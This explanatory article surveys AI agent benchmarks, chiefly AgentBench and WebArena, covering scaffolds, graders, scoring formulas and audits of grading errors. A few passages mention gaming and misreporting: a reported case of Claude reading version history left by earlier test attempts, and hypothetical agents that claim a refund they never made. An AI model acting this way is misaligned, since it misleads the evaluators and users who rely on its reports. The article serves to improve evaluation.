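# AI Agent Benchmarks for Planning, Tool Use and Web Tasks

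## What an agent benchmark consists of

An agent benchmark tests whether an AI system can complete a task. The system receives a goal and a set of tools and works over many steps on a website, a code repository or a database, and a grader decides whether it reached the goal. Most earlier tests of language models needed only a prompt, a response and an answer key. Five of the best-known agent benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024. AgentBench has tasks in eight environments, WebArena uses working copies of websites, and SWE-bench takes its tasks from problems reported in real software. τ-bench has the agent act as a customer-service representative, and AppWorld has it write code to operate everyday apps.

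Designers of later agent benchmarks could build on smaller tests. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) introduced MiniWoB++, a set of toy web pages, each 160 by 210 pixels, on which an agent clicked and typed towards a goal and earned +1 or −1 at the end. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turned household chores, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge, into a text game. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) simulated a shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written shopping requests. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) objected that such environments were only limited versions of real ones.

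### The loop and its parts

Here, an agent is a language model that observes and acts through tools in a loop until it stops. Suppose a customer of a web shop complains that the kettle in order 4417 arrived broken, and the agent's instruction is to refund the order to the card she paid with and tell her the amount. The agent calls an order lookup tool, which returns a record: one kettle, £38.00, delivered on Tuesday, paid by card. It then calls the refund tool with the order number and the amount, receives the reply "request accepted", writes to the customer and stops. The full record of these calls and replies is called the trajectory.

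Zhou and colleagues formally define an environment as a tuple ⟨S, A, O, T⟩, where S is the set of states the websites can be in, A is the set of actions, O is the set of observations, and T : S × A → S is the transition function, which determines the next state from the current state and action. At step *t*, the agent chooses an action based on the instruction, the current observation, and all earlier actions and observations. A reward function then uses the full sequence of actions and states to determine whether the agent succeeded.

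Every attempt has to start from the same state, here a shop in which order 4417 exists and has not been refunded. WebArena includes scripts that reset its websites to a fixed starting state. Without a full reset, data left over from one attempt can help an agent in the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that in some internal tests, the company's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

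The agent sees only what its tools return, not the whole shop. Researchers call this partial observability. In ALFWorld, the agent learns only what its last action did and where it now is. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), it can read or change the database only through tool calls. A WebArena agent gets the page's address, the open tabs and the content of the active tab, as HTML, a screenshot or a trimmed outline of the page's elements. Much of the difficulty is in working out what to check before acting. In the refund task, the customer may have bought two kettles, and an agent that opens only her latest order will not find out. "Request accepted" may mean that the money is on its way or that the refund is waiting for a manager, and the agent needs another look-up to find out which is true.

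The allowed actions can be as low-level as clicks and keystrokes or as high-level as a single command that issues a refund. Designers also set a step limit, because a lost agent could otherwise keep running at great expense. Anthropic's example refund task, for instance, has a limit of ten turns. A tight limit would probably cut off more failures than successes, though it would also turn some slow successes into failures. On the 642 programming tasks of *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) as the median solved run of the same model in the same scaffold.

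A benchmark's aggregate score is usually the success rate, the share of tasks that the grader marks as solved. Some benchmarks also give partial credit. WebShop's reward is roughly the fraction of the shopper's conditions that the purchase meets. If the request is for a red, waterproof shoe in size 9 for under $90, a shoe that is the wrong size but meets the other three conditions earns a reward of 0.75 and counts as a failure in the success rate. An agent can therefore have a middling average reward and a low success rate. Models also vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat tasks and may report the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds (pass@k) or the stricter chance that all *k* do (pass^k).

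### The score belongs to a model and its scaffold

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs software to carry out actions such as clicks and to put earlier steps back into the model's context. This software is called the scaffold, or by many authors the harness. Its designers decide what goes into the context, how tool calls run, how to parse the output, when to retry, what to summarize and when to stop. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) says that all these choices affect the published score, although leaderboards list only the model. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold.

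Larger gaps exist, but they are harder to interpret. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the public results on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench. Across nine scaffolds, the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks, a spread of 29.8 percentage points. They do not claim that the scaffold caused this spread, since the teams behind the entries differed in effort and in how far they tuned scaffold and model to each other. Three entries that paired this model with the same scaffold, at different dates, solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

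*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) comes closer to an experiment. It tested three models on the same 15 shop tasks from τ-bench in four scaffolds, with everything else held fixed. GPT-4o's score varied by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks, depending on the scaffold. Single runs differed by about two tasks by chance, so this is weak evidence about the size of the scaffold's effect.

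*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by contrast, ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on all of its tasks and found that the scaffold mainly affected how many tokens the models used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. How much the scaffold matters probably depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models agree across scaffolds. Its estimates run from 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research. The low estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Claims about a model should therefore be based on tests in several scaffolds, but a company deploying one particular combination of model and scaffold can test just that combination.

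### Five ways to grade one refund

**Matching an answer.** The grader compares the agent's final message with a reference answer, here "£38.00". WebArena has a strict version that requires identical text and a looser one that requires only that the message contains the reference. An agent that writes "I have refunded £38.00" passes the looser version even if it never called the refund tool.

In a **state check**, the grader ignores what the agent wrote and inspects the shop's database for a refund of £38.00 on order 4417, to the right card. This catches the false claim. But if the grader looks only at that entry, it will miss an agent that also refunded order 4418. τ-bench avoids this problem by comparing the whole final database with the one correct result, so its tasks must be written carefully to allow only one. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can still produce the right database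 while breaking the rules, for instance by issuing a return that the customer never confirmed.

**Unit tests** are short programs that run a piece of code and check that it does what it should, so they suit tasks in which the agent delivers code. Suppose the shop wants a script that refunds order 4417 and can handle similar orders later. The tests run the script on fresh copies of the database and check that exactly one refund of the right amount appears each time. If no test covers an order paid for partly with a gift voucher, a script that wrongly refunds the full amount to the card will pass.

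**A model as judge.** A second language model grades the trajectory against written criteria, such as whether the agent refunded the right order and explained the amount. It can handle wording that a string comparison would fail to match. It can also give different verdicts on the same trajectory, and Anthropic advises checking such judges closely against human experts. In the refund task, the judge might accept a confident closing message and overlook that the refund tool had returned an error.

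**Comparison with a reference action sequence.** The grader compares the agent's actions with a list of correct steps, such as looking up order 4417, refunding it and writing to the customer. An agent that instead finds the order through the customer's email address fails, even though the customer gets her refund. Fewer of the benchmark builders cited here defend this method than any other. Zhou and colleagues rejected it because sufficiently complex tasks have many valid solutions, and Anthropic's engineers found that it made their tests brittle.

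A benchmark can combine graders. τ-bench computes its reward as a product, r = r_action × r_output, where r_action is 1 if the final database is right and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. The refund would count only if the money went to the right card and the agent told the customer the amount. People can also grade, and Anthropic treats expert judgement as the standard for calibrating the other methods, but it is slow and expensive.

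### When a score does not show the ability

Readers of a benchmark score usually want to know what the agent can do, but the score is only indirect evidence of that. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a score to reflect the agent's ability, then audits ten benchmarks.

Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Suppose the refund task is meant to test whether an agent can work out which order a vague complaint refers to. If the customer has placed only one order, an agent that ignores the complaint will succeed just as well.

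Outcome validity holds when the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent did the task. Suppose the grader checks for any new refund of £38.00, and the agent refunds another customer's order for the same amount. The attempt passes even though the customer with the broken kettle has not been refunded.

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data or in a place the model can reach during the test. Suppose someone posts the refund task on a public website along with the correct tool calls. A model trained on that page may reproduce the calls from memory, and an agent with web access may find the page during the attempt. Either way, the customer gets her refund and the grader correctly records a success, but that success is not evidence that the agent could handle an unfamiliar order. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong,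 Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes both routes and notes that looking things up is part of the ability being tested on the live web, so a blanket ban on searching would remove some of what the benchmark is meant to test.

These errors can raise or lower a score. A false positive is a recorded success that the agent did not earn, like the refund to the wrong customer. A false negative is a recorded failure where the agent did what the task required, like the order found by email. Zhu and colleagues also count it as a false negative when a capable agent fails because the task is impossible, for example because the refund tool requires a manager's code that exists nowhere in the shop. Dong and colleagues put such cases under "broken task" and keep "false negative" for a grader that rejects a good result. Their distinction is more useful for repairs, since a better grader would not help an agent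 that has no way to issue the refund.

Some failures come from mismatches between the parts of a benchmark. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two of the scaffolds gave the agent a different version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript code, than the grader used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component under its version, and the grader then crashed.

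## AgentBench and its eight environments

AgentBench tests a model in eight environments and combines the results into a single score. Most agent benchmarks at the time covered one environment each, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued gave an incomplete picture of a model's ability as an agent. Three of AgentBench's environments involve code and data, three are games and two are websites. They adapted the household tasks from ALFWorld and the shopping tasks from WebShop, the two smaller tests described earlier, and took the browsing tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded visits to real websites.

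The last column of the table gives the 27 models' average score in the first experiment, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Environment | What the agent sees | What it may do | Metric | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Terminal output | Run bash commands, submit an answer | Success rate | 10.8 |
| Database | Table description, database output | Run one SQL statement per turn, submit an answer | Success rate | 13.0 |
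| Knowledge graph | Results of its own queries | Call seven query tools | F1 | 13.9 |
| Digital card game | Card descriptions, state of the battle | Pick a card, an action and a target | Reward | 12.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | A short story, the host's replies | Ask yes-or-no questions | Share of plot points found | 3.5 |
| Household tasks | Text description of a room | Choose from a list of permitted actions | Success rate | 13.0 |
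| Web shopping | Page text, list of buttons | Search, click | Reward | 30.7 |
| Web browsing | Filtered code of a recorded page | Choose an element, then click, type or select | Share of correct steps | 11.6 |

### One operating-system task, from instruction to check

Each operating-system task starts in a fresh copy of Ubuntu Linux, and a script sets up any files and users the task needs. The agent then has eight rounds. In each round it writes down a thought and takes one action, which can be running bash commands, submitting an answer or declaring that it has finished.

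The prompt includes a worked example in which the agent must count the files in the directory /etc. The agent first runs `ls /etc`, but the list is too long and the environment cuts it off, so the agent runs `ls -1 /etc | wc -l`, which counts the entries instead of printing them. The terminal returns 220, and the agent submits that as its answer.

A chain of scripts then checks the result. Each script receives the agent's answer, *o*₀, and the outputs of all earlier scripts, so that *o*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*o*₀, …, *o*ₖ₋₁). The agent succeeds only if every script exits with code 0, which usually means that a program ran without error. For the file count, one script could work out the true number and a second could compare it with the agent's answer. Other tasks ask for a change to the system, such as making every file in a directory read-only except the user's own. In those tasks the agent submits no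 answer, and the scripts check the system's state. The reliability of the result depends on how carefully the scripts are written. The command in the worked example also counts subdirectories such as cron.hourly, so a script that counted only ordinary files would reject 220.

Eight annotators with programming training wrote about half of the 144 test tasks. They picked challenging problems from 6,000 questions on the forum Stack Overflow and spent about two hours on each. GPT-4 generated most of the rest, and Liu and colleagues kept only those whose reference solution passed the check. This may have favoured GPT-4, which scored highest in this environment.

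### The other seven environments

In the **database** environment, the agent queries or changes a table. If the task is a question, the agent's answer must exactly match the stored answer, though items can be in any order. If the task is to insert or update rows, the grader compares a hash (a short value computed from the data) of the whole table with the hash of the correct table, so an unwanted change to another row also fails the task. A single reply in the wrong format ends the attempt.

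The **knowledge graph** is Freebase, a store of over 45 million entities and 3 billion facts, which is too large to fit in a prompt. For example, to find out who designed a certain rocket engine that burns kerosene and uses a gas-generator cycle, the agent fetches the engines with that cycle and the engines that use kerosene, takes the intersection and follows the "designed by" relation. The agent may take at most 15 actions. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the agent's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it found. An agent that returns two of four right answers and no wrong ones has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

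In the **card game**, Aquawar, the agent plays against a simple program, and each side has a team of four fish with different skills. In one of the game's two versions, the agent also guesses the identities of the opponent's hidden fish. The reward is 0.7 times the win rate plus 0.3 times the share of damage inflicted, so an agent that loses every game can still score above zero.

In a **lateral thinking puzzle**, the agent is given a strange story and must work out what happened. In one example, a man eats turtle soup in a restaurant and then kills himself. GPT-3.5 Turbo hosts the game, splits the true plot into key points and decides which of them the agent has found. None of the other seven environments uses a language model for grading. Liu and colleagues compared the model's grades with human ones and found that two secondary measures were too lenient, while the main one, progress through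 the plot, was about as accurate as human grading.

**Household tasks** are much longer, with an estimated 35 turns each. An agent that gives the same output three times in a row fails immediately. **Web shopping** keeps WebShop's reward, which is based on meeting the shopper's conditions.

In **web browsing**, the agent sees a snapshot of a page at each step, saved while a person was doing the task, instead of a working website. A smaller model first narrows the page to ten candidate elements, and the agent picks one from a multiple-choice list and chooses an operation. The step is correct if both match what the person did. Liu and colleagues scored single steps because even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks.

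### How eight scores become one

In a plain mean of the eight scores, web shopping would dominate because its scores are so high. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average for that environment:

overall score = (1/8) × Σ *s*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the model's score in environment *i*, and *m*ᵢ is the average score of the 27 original models there. A model that is exactly average in every environment gets 1. The averages stay fixed so that later models' scores are on the same scale.

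In a hypothetical benchmark with two environments, the average score is 30 in shopping and 3 in puzzles. Model A scores 60 in shopping and 3 in puzzles, so its weighted score is (60/30 + 3/3)/2 = 1.5. Model B scores 30 and 9, so its weighted score is (30/30 + 9/3)/2 = 2. An unweighted mean would put A well ahead, at 31.5 to 19.5. With the weights, B's six extra points in puzzles count for more than A's 30 extra points in shopping.

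In AgentBench, one point in puzzles adds almost nine times as much to the overall score as one point in shopping. A model that scored 100 in every environment would have an overall score of about 10.1, with 3.6 from puzzles and 0.4 from shopping. The weights made sense as a correction for how hard each environment was in 2023, but they become arbitrary once models improve faster in some environments than in others.

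The conference version of *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) added two models after the weights were final, and their scores show the effect of the weighting. Claude 3 Opus and GLM-4 have almost the same unweighted mean, 36.5 and 36.1, but their overall scores are 3.11 and 2.89. Claude 3 Opus's 36-point lead in household tasks added 0.35 to its overall score, while GLM-4's 33.7-point lead in shopping added 0.14.

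The weights also depend on the choice of the original 27 models. Nineteen were open models, and most of them could do almost none of the household tasks, which pulled the average score on those tasks down to 13. The eight commercial models alone averaged about 36. If the weights were based only on those eight, a point in household tasks would count 1.6 times as much as a point in shopping, instead of 2.4 times.

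### The 2023 experiment

These models are now long out of date, but the experiment still helps show what the benchmark can detect. Liu and colleagues used a basic prompt, usually with a worked example, to instruct all 27 models to give a thought and an action in each turn. When a conversation exceeded about 3,500 tokens, the software kept the original instruction and dropped the oldest messages after it.

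GPT-4 came first with an overall score of 4.01. It led in six of the eight environments and completed 78% of the household tasks. The commercial models averaged 2.15 and the open ones 0.51. The best open model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96, well below GPT-3.5 Turbo at 2.32. The team lacked the computing power to test open models above 70 billion parameters, so the gap is between commercial models and fairly small open ones.

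The team also recorded how each run ended. The figures below are percentages of runs, averaged over the models.

| Environment | Ended normally | Invalid format | Invalid action | Step limit or repetition | Context full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 75.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 23.9 | 0.1 |
| Database | 37.9 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 0.7 |
| Knowledge graph | 30.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 67.9 | 2.0 |
| Digital card game | 51.2 | 38.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
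| Lateral thinking puzzles | 14.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 82.5 | 3.5 |
| Household tasks | 13.1 | 0.0 | 64.1 | 22.1 | 0.7 |
| Web shopping | 54.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 0.0 |
| Web browsing | 56.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 35.0 | 0.0 |

A run could end normally and still fail. In the operating-system environment, 75% of runs ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%, so about 64% of all runs ended normally with a wrong result. In household tasks, a run ends normally when the agent reaches its goal, so the two figures are almost identical.

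Liu and colleagues concluded that models were poor at long-term reasoning, decision-making and following instructions. The evidence on following instructions is strong. Formatting errors alone ended more than half of the database runs, and most household runs ended because the model wrote an action that was not on the list of allowed actions. The evidence on reasoning is weaker, because a tight limit on actions can also stop an agent that is making progress. The knowledge graph tasks had a limit of 15 actions, which equaled the team's estimate of how many turns a task takes. Still, GPT-4 reached an F1 of 58.8 under that limit, so the limit cannot fully explain the poor results.

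Liu and colleagues base their advice on training on small comparisons. Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 13B share a base model, but Vicuna was further trained on people's conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna scored 0.93 overall and Llama 2 scored 0.77, which they took as evidence that training on high-quality conversations helps. But Vicuna's eight-point lead in puzzles adds 0.29 to its overall score, more than the whole 0.16 gap, and without puzzles Llama 2 would be ahead. Llama 2's score depends almost as heavily on the card game, so the comparison supports no firm conclusion either way.

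The 2023 version of AgentBench suggested that training on code could help agents, whereas the conference version calls its effects ambivalent. CodeLlama-13B scored 43.8 in web shopping, compared with 25.3 for Llama 2 13B, but it scored 0.0 in the card game, where Llama 2 13B scored 26.4.

### Does the overall score measure general ability?

The eight numbers behind the score measure different things. GPT-4's 78.0 in household tasks means it completed 39 of 50 tasks. Its 29.0 in web browsing is the percentage of individual steps it got right, and its 16.6 in puzzles is a share of plot points. Dividing each number by an average puts them on a similar scale, but a score of 2 still means something different in each environment.

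The web browsing environment also has the weakness of reference action sequences described earlier, because its grader rejects any step that differs from the annotator's, even if that step leads to the right page.

Scores also depend on whether a model follows the required format. GPT-4 led in almost every environment, but in the database environment it scored 32.0 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 36.7. Strict formatting may be part of the reason, and it may also matter that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rephrased the questions and generated many of the tasks. In web browsing, Claude 2 scored zero while the older Claude scored 25.0, probably more because of how Claude 2 wrote its answers than because of how well it understood web pages.

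The overall score can be used to distinguish GPT-4 from a model with 7 billion parameters, because the latter did worse in every environment. It is much less reliable for ranking models with similar scores, because their order can depend on how the environments are weighted.

### Do trained agents learn the task or the interface?

Developers often train agents on the trajectories of a stronger model. If these come from the same environments as the test, an agent may score higher because it understands its tools better, or only because it has memorized the commands. In *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between these two explanations in six of AgentBench's environments, leaving out the card game and the puzzles.

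Two versions of the test changed only the names of the actions. One used synonyms, such as "press" for "click", and the other used meaningless symbols. The prompt still explained what each action did, so an agent that read the explanations should have done about as well as before.

Some trained agents did far worse. The web shopping score of the mid-sized AgentLM, from a family of models trained on AgentBench trajectories, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with symbols. The largest AgentLM's database score fell from 42 to 2 with synonyms and 13.3 with symbols. GPT-3.5, which had no such training, scored slightly higher in web shopping under both versions. Trained agents often kept using the old names even after a correction. In one household task, an agent wrote "go to desk 1", received a message telling it to use "navigate to" instead, and then wrote "go to drawer 1".

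However, GPT-5 mini's score in web shopping also fell, from 36.2 to 1.25, when symbols replaced the names. Gu and colleagues group it with the untrained models, so either renaming sometimes makes a task harder or sensitivity to names has other causes besides training. They also compared AgentLM with different models, not with the same models before training.

Their tests on AgentGym, a second collection of environments, are better evidence because they compare the same models before and after training. Training raised Qwen3-14B's web shopping score from 9.6 to 88.9, and it still scored above 80 with either set of new names, so most of what it had learned did not depend on the names. But in household tasks, training raised Qwen3-8B's score only with the original names, from 46 to 51. With the new names, the trained model scored 36.5 and 37.5, while the untrained one scored 47 and 52.

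Gu and colleagues also offered agents the old and new names side by side and counted how often they used each. For *K* tasks, their measure of interface reliance is

IR = exp[(1/*K*) Σ log((*n*ₒₗ𝒹 + α)/(*n*ₙₑᵥᵥ + α))]

where the two *n*s are the numbers of calls under the old and new names in a task, and α is a small constant, set to 1, that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no preference. In household tasks, two AgentLM models had values of 15.5 and 9.9, compared with 0.96 for GPT-3.5. In web shopping, their values were close to 1, even though AgentLM's scores there had collapsed under renaming. A preference for old names therefore cannot be the whole explanation, unless the agents made so few calls that the constant pushed the measure towards 1.

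More training sometimes helped. Over eight passes through the training data, Qwen3-8B's database score at first rose with the original names and fell with the new ones, but the gap later narrowed. A developer who watched only the standard score could have stopped training at the worst point. Based on a pattern across environments, Gu and colleagues suspect that agents learn what tools mean more easily when they have few tools and many examples, but they did not test this directly.

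### Later versions and current use

In October 2025, the Tsinghua University group behind the benchmark released a new version, AgentBench FC. According to THUDM's *AgentBench* project page, it uses function calling, in which a model requests a tool in a structured format instead of writing the command as free text. This should reduce failures caused by formatting, but scores from the two versions are not comparable. The new version has five core tasks, according to Steel.dev, which publishes leaderboards for agent benchmarks. The older versions are still available.

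Liu and colleagues kept AgentBench's test tasks private in 2023, but the conference version of the paper states that all the datasets are public, so contamination is now a greater risk.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer still reports AgentBench scores. Steel.dev's *AgentBench* leaderboard lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 58.9%, but that figure is a community submission, not from Anthropic. Two much smaller models, versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, rank above it at 62.0% and 60.0%. Both were trained with AgentRL, a reinforcement learning system for agents that the Tsinghua group has built into the new version of the benchmark. They were probably trained on tasks similar to the benchmark's, in which case their lead over Claude is evidence that the training worked but only weak evidence that they are better agents on other kinds of tasks.

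## WebArena and its self-hosted websites

WebArena gives the agent working websites and counts any route to the goal, whereas AgentBench's web browsing tasks use saved pages and give credit only for repeating what a person once did. WebArena's main sites are an online shop, an administration site where a shop owner manages orders and products, a discussion forum, and a GitLab site where programmers store and review code. Researchers run copies of these sites on their own computers, so an agent can place an order or delete a post without affecting anyone.

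Zhou and colleagues built the sites on open-source software and filled most of them with data from real websites. The shop sells about 90,000 products. The forum has 127,390 posts in 95 communities, and the GitLab site has 300 code repositories. Agents can also use a map of the northeastern United States, a copy of the English Wikipedia from May 2023, user manuals, a calculator and a scratchpad.

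The agent starts each task logged in as a particular user. In the shop, the user is a customer with more than 35 orders over two years, so a request such as "Tell me the status of my latest order and when will it arrive" has a definite answer.

Each site comes as a Docker image, a package containing its software and data. To reset a site, researchers delete the running copy and start a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Zhou's team considered a reset unnecessary after tasks that only look something up. In *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) object that changes from one task carry over into the next. For example, if an agent deletes a product review by mistake, the number of reviews on the site will no longer match the stored answer for a later task that asks for it.

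### What the agent sees and does

The agent can view a page as a screenshot, as HTML or as an accessibility tree, the outline that browsers provide for screen readers. WebArena numbers every element in this tree. On the page for a fax machine, element 1749 is the text "$279.49" and element 1757 is the "Add to Cart" button. The agent adds the machine to the cart by writing `click [1757]`, so it does not have to find the button on a screenshot.

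The agent can also type, hover, scroll and press key combinations. It can open, close and switch tabs, go to a URL, and move back or forward. It ends the attempt with `stop`, followed by an answer if the task requires one. In the 2023 experiment, an attempt could last at most 30 steps. It ended early if the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same view of a page or wrote three invalid actions in a row.

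### From 241 templates to 812 tasks

WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 fill-in-the-blank templates, about 3.4 tasks per template. In some tasks the agent must find information, and in others it must reach a particular page or change something. Some tasks span several sites. In one, the agent must look up Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, work out an efficient route between them on the map, and write the route into a file on GitLab.

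Tasks from one template can differ in difficulty. "Fork metaseq" requires copying one code repository, while "Fork all repos from Facebook" requires copying many. Of the 61 templates with at least one success in 2023, GPT-4 solved every version of only four. Tasks from the same template still have much in common, so results on the 812 tasks are weaker evidence than results on 812 unrelated tasks would be. A revised version of the benchmark, described below, therefore also reports averages by template.

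### How the graders check an answer or a change

In one information task, the agent must find the name and email address of the customer with the phone number 8015551212. It finds the customer's record in the administration site and stops with the answer "Sean Miller, sean@gmail.com". The grader checks only this answer, not how the agent found it.

An exact match works for a question with one short answer, such as the name of the customer with the most cancellations. It would reject "The customer is Sean Miller, and his email is sean@gmail.com", so the phone number task uses the looser match, which checks for required phrases. The answer must contain both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com".

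Checking only for required phrases can pass wrong answers. An agent that copied out the whole customer list would include both phrases, and so would one that wrote "It is not Sean Miller, sean@gmail.com". Zhu and colleagues warn against both problems in their checklist.

A language model grades answers that can be worded in many ways. In one task, the agent must compare walking and driving times between two places, and the references are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min". The model receives the question, a reference and the agent's answer, in a prompt that tells it to help a teacher grade a student. It replies "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct", and only "correct" earns the point. An answer of "2 hours and 58 minutes on foot" should therefore pass, although its wording differs from the reference.

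A task that changes a site needs a different check. One asks the agent to post a question on the forum about whether a visitor needs a car in New York. Suppose the agent opens the forum's New York community, writes a post and submits it. The grader then takes these steps:

1. It gets the new post's address from the final state of the attempt.
2. It opens the post and extracts the text with a line of JavaScript.
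3. It checks that the address belongs to the New York community.
4. It checks that the text contains "a car in NYC".

An agent that only claims to have posted the question will fail. An agent that posts "Do I need a car in New York?" will also fail, because the required phrase is missing. Tasks that ask for a page, such as the list of code changes waiting for the user's review, can be checked more simply by comparing the final URL with a stored one.

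Later benchmarks inherited these graders. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a collection of more tedious browsing tasks, uses the same checks with GPT-4o as the judge.

### Tasks that no agent can complete

Some tasks are deliberately impossible. One asks for the shop's contact number, which appears nowhere on the site. The agent should answer "N/A" or something equivalent, and it fails if it invents a number.

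The published success rates imply that 36 of the 812 tasks are impossible. An agent that immediately answered "N/A" to every task would therefore score about 4.4%. Google's text-bison-001, one of the models in the 2023 experiment, scored only 5.05%.

In the same experiment, removing one sentence from the prompt raised GPT-4's overall score from 11.70% to 14.41%. The sentence told it to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 got 28 of the 36 impossible tasks right but wrongly answered "N/A" to 54.9% of the feasible ones. Without it, GPT-4 got only 16 impossible tasks right but solved 101 feasible ones instead of 67.

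### Results in 2023 and since

The best result for any agent in 2023 was 14.41%, or 117 of 812 tasks. People completed 78.24%, but this figure is based on five computer science students who attempted 170 of the 812 tasks, each from a different template. They took 110 seconds per task on average, whereas tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a later test of desktop work, take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the request, giving an incomplete answer or leaving the task unfinished, so a careful agent could score above 78%.

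Newer agents do much better, but how much better is unclear. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 on 165 of WebArena's tasks. In the best of four settings, WebArena's graders passed 51 tasks, or 30.9%. After people reviewed the failures, the total rose to 63 tasks, or 38.2%. This is the most recent result on WebArena's own tasks among the studies discussed here, but the best agents of late 2026 could probably score much higher. GPT 5.5 was no longer OpenAI's newest model, and it was limited to 25 actions per task.

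Neither figure is directly comparable with the 14.41% from 2023. Gan and colleagues used fewer tasks and a lower step limit. They also gave the agent a structured memory and, in the best setting, written guidance on how to navigate the sites.

Other teams changed different conditions. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes an agent that received extra instructions for each category of site, and its grading included a majority vote among five GPT-4.1 judges. *Web$hell* (2026) used 789 tasks because its authors could not download the Wikipedia data for the other 23. A leaderboard that lists only the agent and its percentage does not show these differences.

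### How often the graders are wrong

Zhu and colleagues estimated in 2025 that problems with string matching made WebArena overestimate agents' performance by 5.2%. Other audits found larger underestimates, because the graders also reject many correct answers.

The most informative audit checked both the passes and the failures assigned by the graders against expert judgments. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 attempts by four models on five web benchmarks. Six web-agent researchers reviewed each attempt's screenshots, actions and reasoning and decided whether it had succeeded. The table gives the success rates on WebArena in percent, and the last column shows the rates with GPT-4o as the judge.

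| Agent's model | Experts | WebArena's graders | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

WebArena's graders underestimated every model, but by different amounts. They ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. In one example, a user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answers in a sentence that names Acadia National Park, and the grader rejects it because it accepts only the exact name.

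The published percentages correspond to 310 attempts on WebArena. The graders passed 81 of them, and the experts agreed with 64 of those passes. The other 17 were false passes, which raised the average score by 5.5 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues reached a similar estimate with different methods. The graders also failed 55 attempts that the experts counted as successes, which lowered the average by 17.7 points. Together, these errors made the average score about 12 points too low.

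The experts' verdicts are also uncertain. A second expert who reviewed GPT-4o's attempts on WebArena agreed with the first in 89.3% of cases. That much disagreement makes individual verdicts doubtful, but it is unlikely to explain Claude's 24-point gap.

Replacing the rules with a model judge would not have solved the problem, because GPT-4o passed too many attempts by each of the four agents. Across the five benchmarks, at least 30% of the attempts that each of the 12 model judges passed were failures according to the experts. Judges often accepted the agent's own account. In a related benchmark with visual tasks, an agent put a box of cereal in the cart without buying it, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

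In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed every attempt. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure. The audit found that 15.3% of the recorded failures were wrong, either because the agent had succeeded or because the task was broken.

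On WebArena, 5 of 23 recorded failures were really successes. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five posts among a forum's top ten that recommended a single book. On WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in ServiceNow's business software, no grading errors were detected among 24 recorded failures. Its graders check the records and fields that the agent was supposed to change, so differences in wording matter much less. This method would not work for every WebArena task, because many ask for an answer and leave no record to check.

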